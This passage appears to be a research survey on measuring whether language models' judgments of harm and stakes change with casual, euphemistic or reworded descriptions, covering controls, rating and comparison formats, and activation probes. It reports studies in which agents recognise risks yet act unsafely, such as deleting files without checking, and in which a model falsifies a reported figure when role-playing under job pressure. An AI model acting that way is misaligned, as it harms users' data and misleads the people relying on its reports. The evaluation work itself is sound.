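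People who joke about an accident rarely list every detail, so the more complete a casual version is, the less it resembles a real message. Matched versions are the right way to test whether tone alone changes the rating, but they can't show how well a model handles a real casual message with half the facts missing, where the best response is often to ask what happened.

### Checking that the facts match

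Someone other than the writer should check the versions, because the writer already knows what they are supposed to mean. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers checked 100 dilemmas that a model had altered. They judged that all 100 kept the core moral conflict and that 94% passed all five yes-or-no checks, which also covered unintended changes. For a stakes test, keeping the core conflict isn't enough, because a reworded accident report can leave out the hospital stay and still clearly describe the same accident.

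A specific checklist can help confirm that only the wording has changed. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) studied models that judge whether an AI agent has broken a safety policy. Three annotators compared each rewritten policy with the original on six points, including how strongly it forbids something, which exceptions it allows and who has the burden of proof. For an accident, the checklist could cover the substance, the number of people exposed, the treatment, the outcome and how certain the speaker is about each.

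Checkers should be blind to the result the tester expects. One way to arrange this is to show each person only one version and ask how many people breathed in the gas, how long they were in hospital and how they are now. If readers of the casual version answer differently from readers of the neutral one, the versions don't match. The tester can also ask how ill the workers probably were during those two nights. If the answers to that question differ by version, that would be direct evidence of information leakage, since readers could only be guessing from the tone.

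Models can do some of this checking more cheaply. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), two models separately checked whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and task constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. The researchers then inspected 50 of the paraphrases and found no changes in meaning. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, warn that if a model decides which edits change the right answer, the experiment "tests a model against itself". If leaving out the hospital stay doesn't affect a model's rating of the accident, the model may also miss the omission when it checks the text. Chen and colleagues had people decide which edits change the right answer, and used three families of models to write the edits, verify them and judge the results.

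### Separating tone from everything else

Even a perfectly matched casual version differs from the neutral one in more than tone, because it also has different words in a different order. A paraphrase control shows how much that matters. It rewrites the neutral version in an equally neutral way:

> There was a chlorine gas leak at a swimming pool. Three workers inhaled the gas, stayed in hospital for two nights and made a full recovery.

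If the model's rating falls by a point for both the paraphrase and the casual version, there is no reason to attribute the drop to the joke. The paraphrase has to change the wording about as much as the casual version does. Replacing a single word would make the model look steadier than it is, so it is useful to check that the wording has changed substantially. One paraphrase in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reorders a sentence about a spaniel and a watercolor painting in the rain, and changes "usual waterproof walking coat" to "regular waterproof walking coat".

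Another useful condition supplies the full facts. The tester attaches the same fact list to every version, then checks whether the difference between the neutral and casual ratings shrinks. Here is an invented result, using the casual version that left out the hospital stay:

| | Neutral rating | Casual rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Message with fact list | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

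Three-quarters of the drop disappears when the model has all the facts, which suggests that the model was mostly guessing at the missing ones. Missing facts can't explain the remaining half point. But the list also adds several lines of dry text, which may have shrunk the drop by diluting the joke. To measure that effect, the tester could attach an equally dry list of irrelevant facts, such as the pool's depth and opening hours.

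The last remedy is to ask about severity and probability separately. Suppose the story stops just after three people have breathed in the gas. A tester can ask how likely any of them is to need a night in hospital, and how bad it would be if they did. "Lol" can reasonably lower the answer to the first question but is irrelevant to the second. A single rating of the stakes would combine the two answers, so a reasonable change in probability could look like a mistake about severity.

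### Edits that should change the rating

The precautions so far apply to edits that change only the wording. The other half of the test is the meaning-change control, a small edit that changes a fact:

| Change to the neutral version | What should happen to the severity rating |
|---|---|
| "two nights" becomes "two hours" | It falls |
| "recovered fully" becomes "recovered partly" | It rises |
| "Three workers" becomes "Thirty workers" | It rises if the question is about total harm, and stays the same if it is about harm to each person |
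| "swimming pool" becomes "water park" | It stays the same |

The water park edit changes a fact unrelated to severity, so it can show whether a model reacts to any new detail. Making each edit in the casual, hypothetical and euphemistic versions is also useful, because a model's judgment might reflect the workers' only partial recovery in an incident report but not in a joke.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested edits like these in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 short moral scenarios from a set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated 0.95 with people's. They changed a few words in each, or sometimes a single letter. For example, one changed letter turned cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" into cutting it off "to shave him".

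The human raters were 374 Americans, each randomly assigned to the original or the reworded scenarios. They rated how ethical each action was, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. The models received the same instructions as the people, including a warning that strange words in the scenarios were not errors.

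In one scenario, someone closes an elevator door before an elderly neighbor can get in. The reworded version replaces the neighbor with an elderly mosquito. People's average rating went from −2.36 to 1.22, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.47 to −3.28. The results for all 30 scenarios show the same tendency:

| Rater | Average size of the change in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings |
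|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 |

On the original scenarios, all four models' ratings correlated at least 0.97 with people's. Someone who tested only those scenarios would have concluded that the models judge almost exactly as people do.

The evidence is stronger for the two GPT models than for the others. After Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the correlations for Llama and Centaur in the last column were not reliably different from the human one. Some edits were also poor controls because they barely changed people's ratings. People gave 3.14 to someone who drove an hour out of their way to pick up a friend, and 3.01 when the hour was changed to a second. Human raters usually disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, perhaps because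 some, such as one about an elderly mosquito, were hard to interpret. A tester should therefore collect human ratings first and keep only the edits that people agree should matter. The ratings also measured how ethical an action is, which can change even when the amount of harm doesn't.

The models are also old. GPT-3.5-Turbo came out in 2023, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 in 2024. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) discusses the result alongside a slightly more optimistic one by other researchers, but doesn't repeat the experiment. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 30 scenarios on a 2026 model.

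There is newer evidence from related tasks. Chen and colleagues had seven models judge whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence, and scored them on two measures:

S = share of meaning-preserving edits after which the verdict stayed the same

R = share of meaning-changing edits after which the verdict changed

A model that never changes its verdict (S = 1, R = 0) and one that always does (S = 0, R = 1) are both useless, but both average 0.5, so a tester has to report S and R separately. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) likewise combines paraphrases, which should not change a judge's score, with answers whose meaning has been inverted, which should.

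Chen and colleagues asked for graded scores and set the cut-off between verdicts themselves, so that they could compare the models at an S of at least 0.90. At that level, the average S was 0.945 but the average R was only 0.319, meaning that the models missed about two-thirds of the changes that should have altered their verdict. They detected broader claims ("in all basins" instead of "in this basin") more often than more confident ones, with a difference in R of 0.121. If the same is true of accident reports, a model may detect that three workers have become thirty but miss the difference between "may have breathed in chlorine" and "breathed in chlorine". A stakes test should therefore include both kinds of edit.

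Weng and colleagues got a more encouraging result. When they replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, their four main models changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always in the expected direction. Rewrites that kept the policy's meaning raised the share of changed verdicts by at most 9.1 percentage points over repeating the identical prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model that they tested separately, showed no such increase. Weng and colleagues describe the models' reactions to meaningful and meaningless changes as comparable in strength, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They edited the policy rather than the events being judged, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Schröder and colleagues. But it shows that some newer models respond strongly to a change in meaning, and that the 2025 result is a poor guide to models in general.

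### Variations that add facts

Some variations look like reframing but give the model new information. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas in which one of the two options breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. Three variations each change one aspect of the story. The last column gives the average shift toward breaking the rule among 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas.

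| Variation | Change to the hostage dilemma | Human shift |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes by the gang | 8.3 points |
| Emotional | A recording captures the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 10.5 points |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | 12.2 points |

Most of the models' shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, also toward breaking the rule. Unlike people, the models on average shifted most in response to the consequentialist variation.

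These shifts are not framing errors in themselves. Sauter and Schirmer intended the variations to preserve the physical consequences, but preventing further crimes is an additional consequence, which a model should take into account. Making the hostages "your family" may be a good reason to choose differently, although it doesn't make death any worse for the people killed. A model could reasonably become more willing to kill the leader while its estimate of the harm to each hostage stayed the same. The emotional variation is harder to classify because it makes the kidnapping more vivid but also reveals that the hostages were alive and terrified at the time of the recording. A test of vividness alone would need a base version that states those facts in plain language.

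Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they had no control for morally irrelevant changes. The consequentialist and emotional versions averaged 46 and 49 words, compared with 36 for the base version, so part of the shift might have come from adding any clause at all. Adding a clause of the same length about the color of the gang's van would show how large that part is.

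## How do you ask a model how serious something is?

A rewording test needs a question as well as matched versions of an accident. The model's answer can depend on the question's wording, the order of the answer options, and whether the reply has to be a number, a word or a sentence. A tester who asks in only one way can't tell whether a joke changed the model's estimate of the harm or only its answer to that type of question.

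There are four main ways to ask:

| Method | Example | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rating | "How serious was the harm, from 0 to 10?" | The direction and rough size of a shift, even one that affects every event | Shifts smaller than a step, or past the end of the scale |
| Forced yes or no | "Was this a serious accident?" | A shift across the line between serious and not serious | A shift that stays on one side of the line |
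| Paired comparison | "Which was worse, this accident or a broken wrist?" | Small shifts between events of similar severity | A shift that affects both events equally |
| Free text, coded by a second model | "In your own words, how serious was this?" | Hesitation, conditions and refusals | Small shifts, and anything the second model misreads |

### Numerical ratings

Ratings are easy to compare across framings. If every casual version scores a point lower than its neutral counterpart, the two averages will differ by a point. The main weakness is that ratings can be too coarse to show small shifts. A model that answers in whole numbers may give the chlorine accident a 6 in both wordings even if the joke nearly lowered the rating to a 5.

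Some models let testers see the probability of each possible answer, which recovers the lost detail:

expected rating = sum of (each score × its probability)

If the model gives a 6 with 90% probability and a 5 with 10%, its expected rating is 5.9. If the casual version changes those probabilities to 60% and 40%, the expected rating falls to 5.6, although the most likely answer is still 6. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues calculated ratings this way on a scale from 1 to 7 in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025). If a model's probabilities aren't available, a tester can ask many times and average the answers.

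The question also needs several versions. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, ran 1,353,104 trials to find out how much a model's moral judgments depend on the form of the question. The trials covered ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 configurations, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. The 20 dilemmas covered subjects such as assisted dying and sacrificing some people to save others. In each, one option harms someone or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Each story stayed the same while the question changed. The main results use 18 of the dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

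For the rating part, Huang combined four features of the question:

- **Scale:** 0 to 10, or 0 to 100.
- **Wording:** how acceptable the option is, how right it is, or how far someone should choose it.
- **Direction:** the high end of the scale means approval, or it means disapproval.
- **Option:** the model rates the harmful option, or the alternative.

That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 versions, each asked in a fresh conversation. Huang converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and combined them into one number per dilemma:

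θ = average rating of the harmful option − average rating of the alternative

A θ of +1 means complete support for the harmful option, −1 means complete support for the alternative, and 0 is a tie. Ratings differed by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of the question, depending on the configuration. Across dilemmas, they spanned 1.35 to 1.98 of the 2 available units, so the ratings mostly reflected the dilemma rather than the form of the question.

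The choice between 0–10 and 0–100 accounted for only 2–3% of the variation between versions. Wording accounted for about 45%, direction for 20%, and particular combinations of the two for another 25%. Random variation between repeats was small by comparison. A tester who can ask only six questions per accident will therefore usually learn more by asking six versions of the question once each than by asking one version six times.

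These results are about moral acceptability. Severity might be easier to rate consistently, because there is no competing option to weigh, but nobody seems to have tested this with the same 24-version design.

### Yes-or-no questions

Some systems need a yes-or-no answer. A content filter has to block a message or let it through, even if it can grade the harm on a fine scale. A simple way to check such answers is to reverse the question. A model that answers yes to "Is this toxic?" should answer no to "Is this non-toxic?"

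Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, did this with 14 model judges, meaning models that people use to grade or classify text. They used 1,000 items each for toxicity, truthfulness and grammar, and 300 for jailbreak detection, which asks whether a response gives usable help with a prohibited goal. Here is how often some of the judges contradicted themselves:

| Judge | Toxicity | Jailbreak detection | Average of all four tasks |
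|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2% | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 2.1% | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2% | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.9% | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.2% | 80.1% | 66.3% |

The smallest models did worst, but larger models weren't always more consistent. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, while the 7B version did so on 6%. The Llama models were biased toward yes and the OpenAI models toward no, all by less than 2.5 percentage points. These small biases would have given little indication of the contradictions, because wrong yeses and wrong noes partly cancel out. Hwang and colleagues changed only the question and didn't test euphemisms.

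In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas and collected about 27,000 decisions. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability. He has just finished a job at a store that would be easy to rob. Some prompts proposed that he should rob the store and others that he should not, and the model had to agree or disagree. Elkins and Chun counted agreeing with "should" or disagreeing with "should not" as endorsing the action.

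| Models | Endorsement under "should" | Endorsement under "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models (1–4 billion parameters) | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models agreed with only 23% of the "should not" proposals, about the same as their 24% for "should". They mostly answered "disagree" to both, and the scoring counted the half of those answers that rejected a "should not" proposal as endorsements, which produced the 77%. That figure is therefore not evidence that the models came to endorse robbery and other dubious acts when someone argued against them.

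Two people read 198 of the responses to see what the models had argued. Of the 102 that the scoring counted as endorsements, 39 weren't, and 25 of those 39 opposed the action. In 13% of all the responses they read, the reasoning contradicted the decision. The answer format may have contributed, because it made models state their decision before their reasoning.

Elkins and Chun's *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), a companion study with overlapping dilemmas, told models to think first. Across 23 models and 39,975 decisions, the gap between the highest and lowest endorsement rates for a dilemma averaged 52 percentage points. Negation can't explain all of that gap, because two of the four versions also mentioned the goal, as in "save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store".

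### Answer word, position and verdict

Suppose a model answers no to "Do you approve of robbing the store?" and no to "Do you oppose robbing the store?" It may avoid the word "yes", favor whichever option comes last in the prompt, or tend to reject whatever it is asked about. Reversing the question reveals the contradiction but can't distinguish between these causes. Huang separated them in three steps:

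1. **Change "approve" to "oppose".** Supporting the action now takes a "no" instead of a "yes". Let d be the model's rate of support when support takes a "yes", minus its rate when support takes a "no". A consistent model has a d of 0.
2. **Change "yes or no" to "no or yes".** This reverses any effect of position but leaves any effect of the word alone, so two averages separate them:

   word effect = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

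   position effect = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

3. **Replace the words with letters.** The prompt says to answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, and other versions swap the letters and their order. If the model still favors the affirmative answer, the word "yes" can't be the reason. Huang calls this verdict attachment.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest inconsistency. With "yes" listed first, its d was −0.91, meaning its support for the harmful option was 91 percentage points lower when supporting it required answering "yes" rather than "no". The word effect was −0.70 and the position effect −0.21, which implies a d of −0.49 with "no" first. Its verdict attachment was close to zero. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because Huang could decode fewer than half of the planned sets of yes-or-no answers from this configuration.

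GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a verdict attachment of +0.42 when it answered with letters, the largest in the study. Yet it was nearly consistent on the ordinary reversed-question check, with a d of −0.08. A model can pass that check despite having both a tendency to affirm and a tendency to avoid the word "yes", because the two can cancel out in a yes-or-no question.

The +0.42 depends on how the question is reversed, though. When Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping "approve" for "oppose", Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, which was not reliably different from zero. So the original result may reflect those two verbs more than a general preference for affirming things.

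All 23 configurations had at least one effect distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did after Huang corrected for the number of comparisons and ignored effects of 0.05 or less. Reasoning often reduced the effects, but unevenly. It moved Sonnet 4.5's d most of the way to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the position effect but left the word effect in place.

### Why extreme cases hide sensitivity

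A model can also look consistent because the cases are too easy. Huang describes a yes-or-no choice with this formula:

p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here p is the probability of supporting the harmful option, and θ is the model's position according to its ratings. The value m is how far, and in which direction, the form of the question pushes the model. The value s is how gradually the model's answers change from no to yes as θ rises, so a small s means a sharp change. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.

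With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the same push has very different effects:

| Case | Pushed toward support | Pushed away from support | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear (θ = 0.8) | more than 99.9% | 99.8% | about 0.2 points |
| Fairly clear (θ = 0.4) | 99.8% | 88% | 12 points |
| Close (θ = 0.1) | 95% | 27% | 68 points |

This model would look almost perfectly steady if tested only on clear cases, but a tester who used close cases would find that it often reverses its answer.

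Three of Huang's configurations had small word and position effects for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of the 18 dilemmas near its tie point and still showed little word effect (m = −0.03), which is good evidence of steadiness. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near its tie point, and the fitted formula suggested that larger effects were hidden. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (s = 0.03) that the data couldn't show whether it was steady or larger effects were hidden.

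In a question such as "Was this a serious accident?", θ would be the distance between the event and the model's own threshold for "serious". A paper cut and a plane crash are both so far from that threshold that a joking description is unlikely to change the model's answer. An accident that puts three workers in hospital for two nights may be closer. To find close cases, a tester can describe many events neutrally, ask about each one several times, and keep those that get both yes and no answers. The comparison between wordings should then use new answers, because an event may have got mixed answers by chance.

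### Choosing the worse of two harms

Paired comparisons avoid the question of what a 6 out of 10 means. The Bradley–Terry model turns many of these choices into one numerical scale by giving each item a value v such that:

P(i judged worse than j) = σ(v_i − v_j)

A computer finds the values that best fit the recorded choices. Suppose the chlorine accident has a value of 2.0 and a broken wrist has a value of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, so the model should judge the accident worse 75% of the time. Now suppose that euphemistic wording lowers the value of anything it describes by 0.8:

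| Accident | Broken wrist | Difference in value | Accident judged worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral (2.0) | Neutral (0.9) | 1.1 | 75% |
| Euphemistic (1.2) | Neutral (0.9) | 0.3 | 57% |
| Euphemistic (1.2) | Euphemistic (0.1) | 1.1 | 75% |

In the last row, the model's severity estimates for both injuries are lower than in the first row, but its choices are the same. The formula uses only the differences between estimates, so changing every estimate by the same amount doesn't affect the result. If a tester fits one scale to the neutral versions and another to the euphemistic versions, the two scales can match perfectly even though euphemism lowered every estimate.

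The solution is to compare items across framings. The simplest way is to compare every version of every event with a few anchor items whose wording stays the same. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) placed four reference outcomes on a harm scale for Qwen2.5, from a ten-minute wait for an online service to a hundred deaths. Outcomes like these could serve as anchors.

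Anchors work best when they are about as bad as the event. Against a trivial anchor with a value of −4, the same euphemism would only change the model's choices from 99.8% to 99.5%. As with other extreme cases, few tests could detect a change that small.

Anchors also save money. Forty events in four wordings make 160 texts and 12,720 possible pairs. Comparing each text with five anchors, in both orders, takes only 1,600 questions. With so many pairs missing, counting wins is less reliable. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which counting wins and the Bradley–Terry model performed almost identically when every pair was available, but Bradley–Terry did slightly better when some were missing.

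The order of the two items also matters. If a model picks the accident over the wrist 85% of the time when the accident comes first, it should pick the accident just as often when it comes second. *Who can we trust?* (2026) warns that model judges can break this rule because they favor the item in a particular position. If the model picks the accident only 65% of the time when it comes second, the average of 75% is a better estimate than either figure alone. The items' labels can matter too. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, asked Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, whom a self-driving car should spare. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed its preferences.

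### Do comparisons reveal differences or invent them?

Comparisons can pick up differences that ratings miss. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees* also cites a result in which ChatGPT-3.5 judged the difficulty of test questions better by comparing pairs (a rank correlation of 0.404) than by rating them one at a time (0.183).

*Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from medicine too. Models decided which of two patient messages was more urgent. Each message belonged to one of six levels, from needing emergency care to needing no medical attention. On messages from an online medical forum, the medical model MedGemma 27B was right 89% of the time when the two messages were at least four levels apart, and 70% of the time when they were less than two levels apart.

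Gatto and colleagues also had models sort inboxes of about 30 messages, either by comparing pairs or by assigning each message directly to one of the six levels. Direct labels left many messages tied. Three models without special training each sorted three inboxes, and comparing pairs placed the most and least urgent messages more accurately in six of the nine cases. The advantage was modest and inconsistent, since Qwen3 32B did better with direct labels on two of its three inboxes.

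But comparisons are also more sensitive to style. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers and rewrote the one a model had judged worse to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. This reversed 35% of the model's choices in direct comparisons, but only 9% of the preferences implied by its ratings. In another experiment, both answers followed the instructions equally well. The models gave them equal ratings 85% to 93% of the time, but chose the tie option in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. All four models dated from 2024.

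*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found a similar gap in GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini. The models rated pairs of good answers only 0.19 and 0.36 points apart on average, on a 10-point scale, but when they had to pick the better answer, about 95% of a model's 50 choices on a typical question went the same way. GPT-4o mini's majority choice was the first answer on 72% of the questions, so some of its consistency probably came from the order of the answers.

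A tester should therefore ask whether each version of the accident, casual or neutral, is worse than a broken wrist, rather than which version is worse. The two versions state the same facts, so a model comparing them has only the style to go on, and it will probably pick one anyway. The broken wrist gives it a real difference to judge, but style can still affect the answer. If the model picks the wrist as worse more often against the casual version than against the neutral one, it may have judged the casually described accident to be milder, or it may just be less inclined to pick a jokey text as the worse one.

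### Free text coded by a second model

The last method lets the model answer in its own words, and a second model, the coder, sorts the answers into categories. Because the model isn't choosing from a fixed set of answers, it can't avoid "yes" or favor the first option.

Huang asked the models to state what they would do in each dilemma, without using yes, no or a letter. Two coders from different model families then labeled each answer as choosing the harmful option, choosing the alternative, or making no clear commitment. Both coders recognized a choice in 97.5% of the 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored, and they never assigned opposite choices to the same answer. The choices also matched the models' own ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87.

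Elkins and Chun got worse results when they tested whether GPT-4o mini could replace their human coders, who had marked some answers as uncertain or as refusals. The model identified clear support and clear opposition nearly as well as people did, but it never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. GPT-5 mini also classified every answer as support or opposition.

These results are more compatible than they look. Few answers in Huang's study took no side, and all 159 disagreements between the coders were about whether an answer took a side. When Huang checked 120 difficult answers by hand, he also disagreed with the coders mainly on that point. So a model can usually tell which side an answer takes, but is less reliable at recognizing that an answer takes no side.

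Severity is harder to code because it is a matter of degree. A coder could score "That sounds nasty, glad they're all okay" as a 3 or a 6. The coder may also react to tone, giving a lower score when the first model answers a joke with a joke, even if the advice is the same. A tester would then wrongly conclude that the first model had underestimated the harm.

It helps to have the coder record something concrete. Gatto and colleagues had a model label the urgency of most of their messages based on what the clinician told the patient to do in reply. Advice to go to the emergency department meant the highest urgency, and advice to look after oneself at home meant a low one. A cheerful "get yourself to the ER!" and a formal referral should get the same code. But advice reflects caution as well as the estimate of harm, so this works better for urgency than for the severity of an accident that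 is already over.

### Choosing a method for severity

Numerical ratings are the best main method for measuring severity. They can show a shift that affects every event, style affects them less than it affects paired choices, and they don't require a line between serious and not serious. For the chlorine accident, a tester could ask how serious, how severe and how bad the harm to the workers was, asking each question once with 10 as the worst harm and once with 10 as no harm. That makes six questions for each of the four wordings, or 24 per accident. The events should include some in the middle of the scale, where ratings have room to move both ways.

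Comparisons with anchors are a good second method, especially when whole-number ratings are too coarse. If the casual version is rated lower and is also chosen less often as the more serious option, the model probably judged the harm to be milder. If only the comparisons change, the shift may be too small for the ratings to show, or the model may be avoiding the jokey option. Expected ratings, or averages over more questions, can help tell these apart.

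Free-text answers are worth collecting for a sample of events, and people should check the ones that seem to avoid the question. Yes-or-no questions are mainly useful for testing a system that makes yes-or-no decisions. The tester should use the system's exact question as well as reversed and reordered versions, because a system that is consistent on average can still fail with the one wording it uses.

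## Do a model's actions and internal activity reflect the stakes it reports?

A model may consider how serious an outcome is only when someone asks it to rate the stakes. For example, an agent might rate the loss of a user's only backup 9 out of 10, then delete the backup while tidying a disk. In that case, ratings that stay steady across different wordings would be weak evidence of how the agent behaves when a user words a request casually.

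Testers can also try to infer a model's estimate of the stakes from its actions or from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. Both are indirect evidence, because actions also depend on the model's attitude to risk, and activations contain information that the model may not use.

### Recognizing a risk and acting on it

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, gave nine models, all now old, the same risky situations in three forms. The situations came from 328 logs of simulated agents using software tools. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space.

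| What the model received | What counted as a pass | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| A short summary: the agent deleted files without checking their importance | Saying that this is risky | Over 98% |
| The full log of instructions and commands | Saying that this is risky | 60–88% |
| The log up to just before the risky step | Continuing safely | 5–26% |

The summaries were easier partly because they pointed out the mistake, while a reader of the log has to notice it. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "risky" would have passed the first two tests. Tang and colleagues also kept only logs in which an earlier agent had done something risky, so agents may usually act more safely than this.

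Even so, a failure to recognize danger can't explain all the unsafe behavior. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised the share of safe continuations from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 9% to 54% for GPT-4o.

### Judging someone else and acting oneself

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) matched the two situations more closely. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. If the figure were below 30, the hospital would get a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. She can report 38 minutes, report 29, or ask for an extension. One version asks which option Dana should choose, while the other begins "You are Dana" and asks the model to choose. Both versions give the same facts in the same order.

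OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure. When it played Dana, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

Each scenario also has a twin without the pressure, which replaces the bonus and the threatened jobs with mundane details. The main measure is:

gap = probability of the wrong option when acting − its probability when judging

excess = gap with pressure − gap without pressure

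| OLMo-3, 136 scenarios | Acting | Judging | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pressure | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Without pressure | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

The excess was 0.054 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.021 to 0.086. Most of the gap therefore existed even without pressure. One likely reason is that the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately. By a simpler count, OLMo-3 mostly took an action it had judged wrong in 19% of the scenarios under pressure and 10% without it, but the confidence interval for that difference reaches zero. The 136 scenarios aren't a random sample, because Reblitz-Richardson selected them partly by how the model acted.

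Paraphrasing questions like the one about Dana changed OLMo-3's preferred option in 30% of scenarios, so some contradictions could come from unstable judgments. But in the 67 scenarios where all four wordings produced the same judgment, the excess was larger, at 0.079. If unstable judgments were the only cause, it would have been smaller.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also had a gap. The test detected no gap in Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 or GPT-OSS-20B (without reasoning). Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct start from the same base model, so the difference between them must come from later training.

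Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought OLMo-3's and Llama's actions closer to their own judgments. But in separate scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm someone, such reasoning moved OLMo-3 toward obeying the rule. Reasoning about the stakes evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will act on the size of the harm. The scenarios also measure judgments of right and wrong, so a model could act against its judgment without changing its estimate of the harm.

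### Stated risk and risky choices

Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, measured both a risk estimate and a choice. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through hidden crosswinds, assigned a patient an urgency level, and divided money between safer and riskier investments. In each task they also rated the risk from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues sorted the choices into five categories and fitted this formula:

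log(P(Y ≤ k) / P(Y > k)) = θ_k − βx

Here x is the stated risk, rescaled from 0 to 1, and Y is the choice, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (most aggressive). β measures how strongly choices follow stated risk, and the θ values measure how cautious someone is at a given stated risk. The formula can therefore distinguish the two climbers who agree about the danger of a slope but make different decisions.

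All six models chose more cautiously when they stated a higher risk. The table shows how often a model made its most common choice when its stated risk was about the same:

| Model | Drone | Patient | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 91% | 83% |
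| Grok 4 | 78% | 66% | 97% |

Grok 4 was also the most aggressive of the six models with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The other models kept nearly the same order of caution across all three tasks. The human participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the models fell in a narrow band. Some of that difference is expected, because six models will usually span a smaller range than 100 people.

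The agreement between ratings and choices doesn't show that the ratings guided the choices. Participants rated the drone's environment after the flight, when they could already see what they had done. A patient's urgency level is also nearly a second rating of the same risk.

Sun and colleagues didn't test reworded situations, but the same method would be useful there. If a casual description lowered the risk the model stated and made its choices correspondingly bolder, the wording probably changed its estimate of the risk. If its choices became bolder while the stated risk stayed the same, the wording probably changed its attitude toward risk.

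### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as high stakes, from a model's internal activity. McKenzie and colleagues built theirs for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 80 layers of computation:

1. **Record the activations.** At layer 31, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 8,192 numbers.
2. **Combine the tokens.** The simplest probe averages the lists. The version that McKenzie and colleagues mainly used learns to give some tokens more weight than others.
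3. **Calculate a score.** The simplest probe multiplies each of the 8,192 averages by a weight and adds up the results. The function σ then turns the total s into a probability: P(high stakes) = σ(s).
4. **Train the weights.** A computer adjusts them until the probe labels the training texts as accurately as possible. The language model itself doesn't change.

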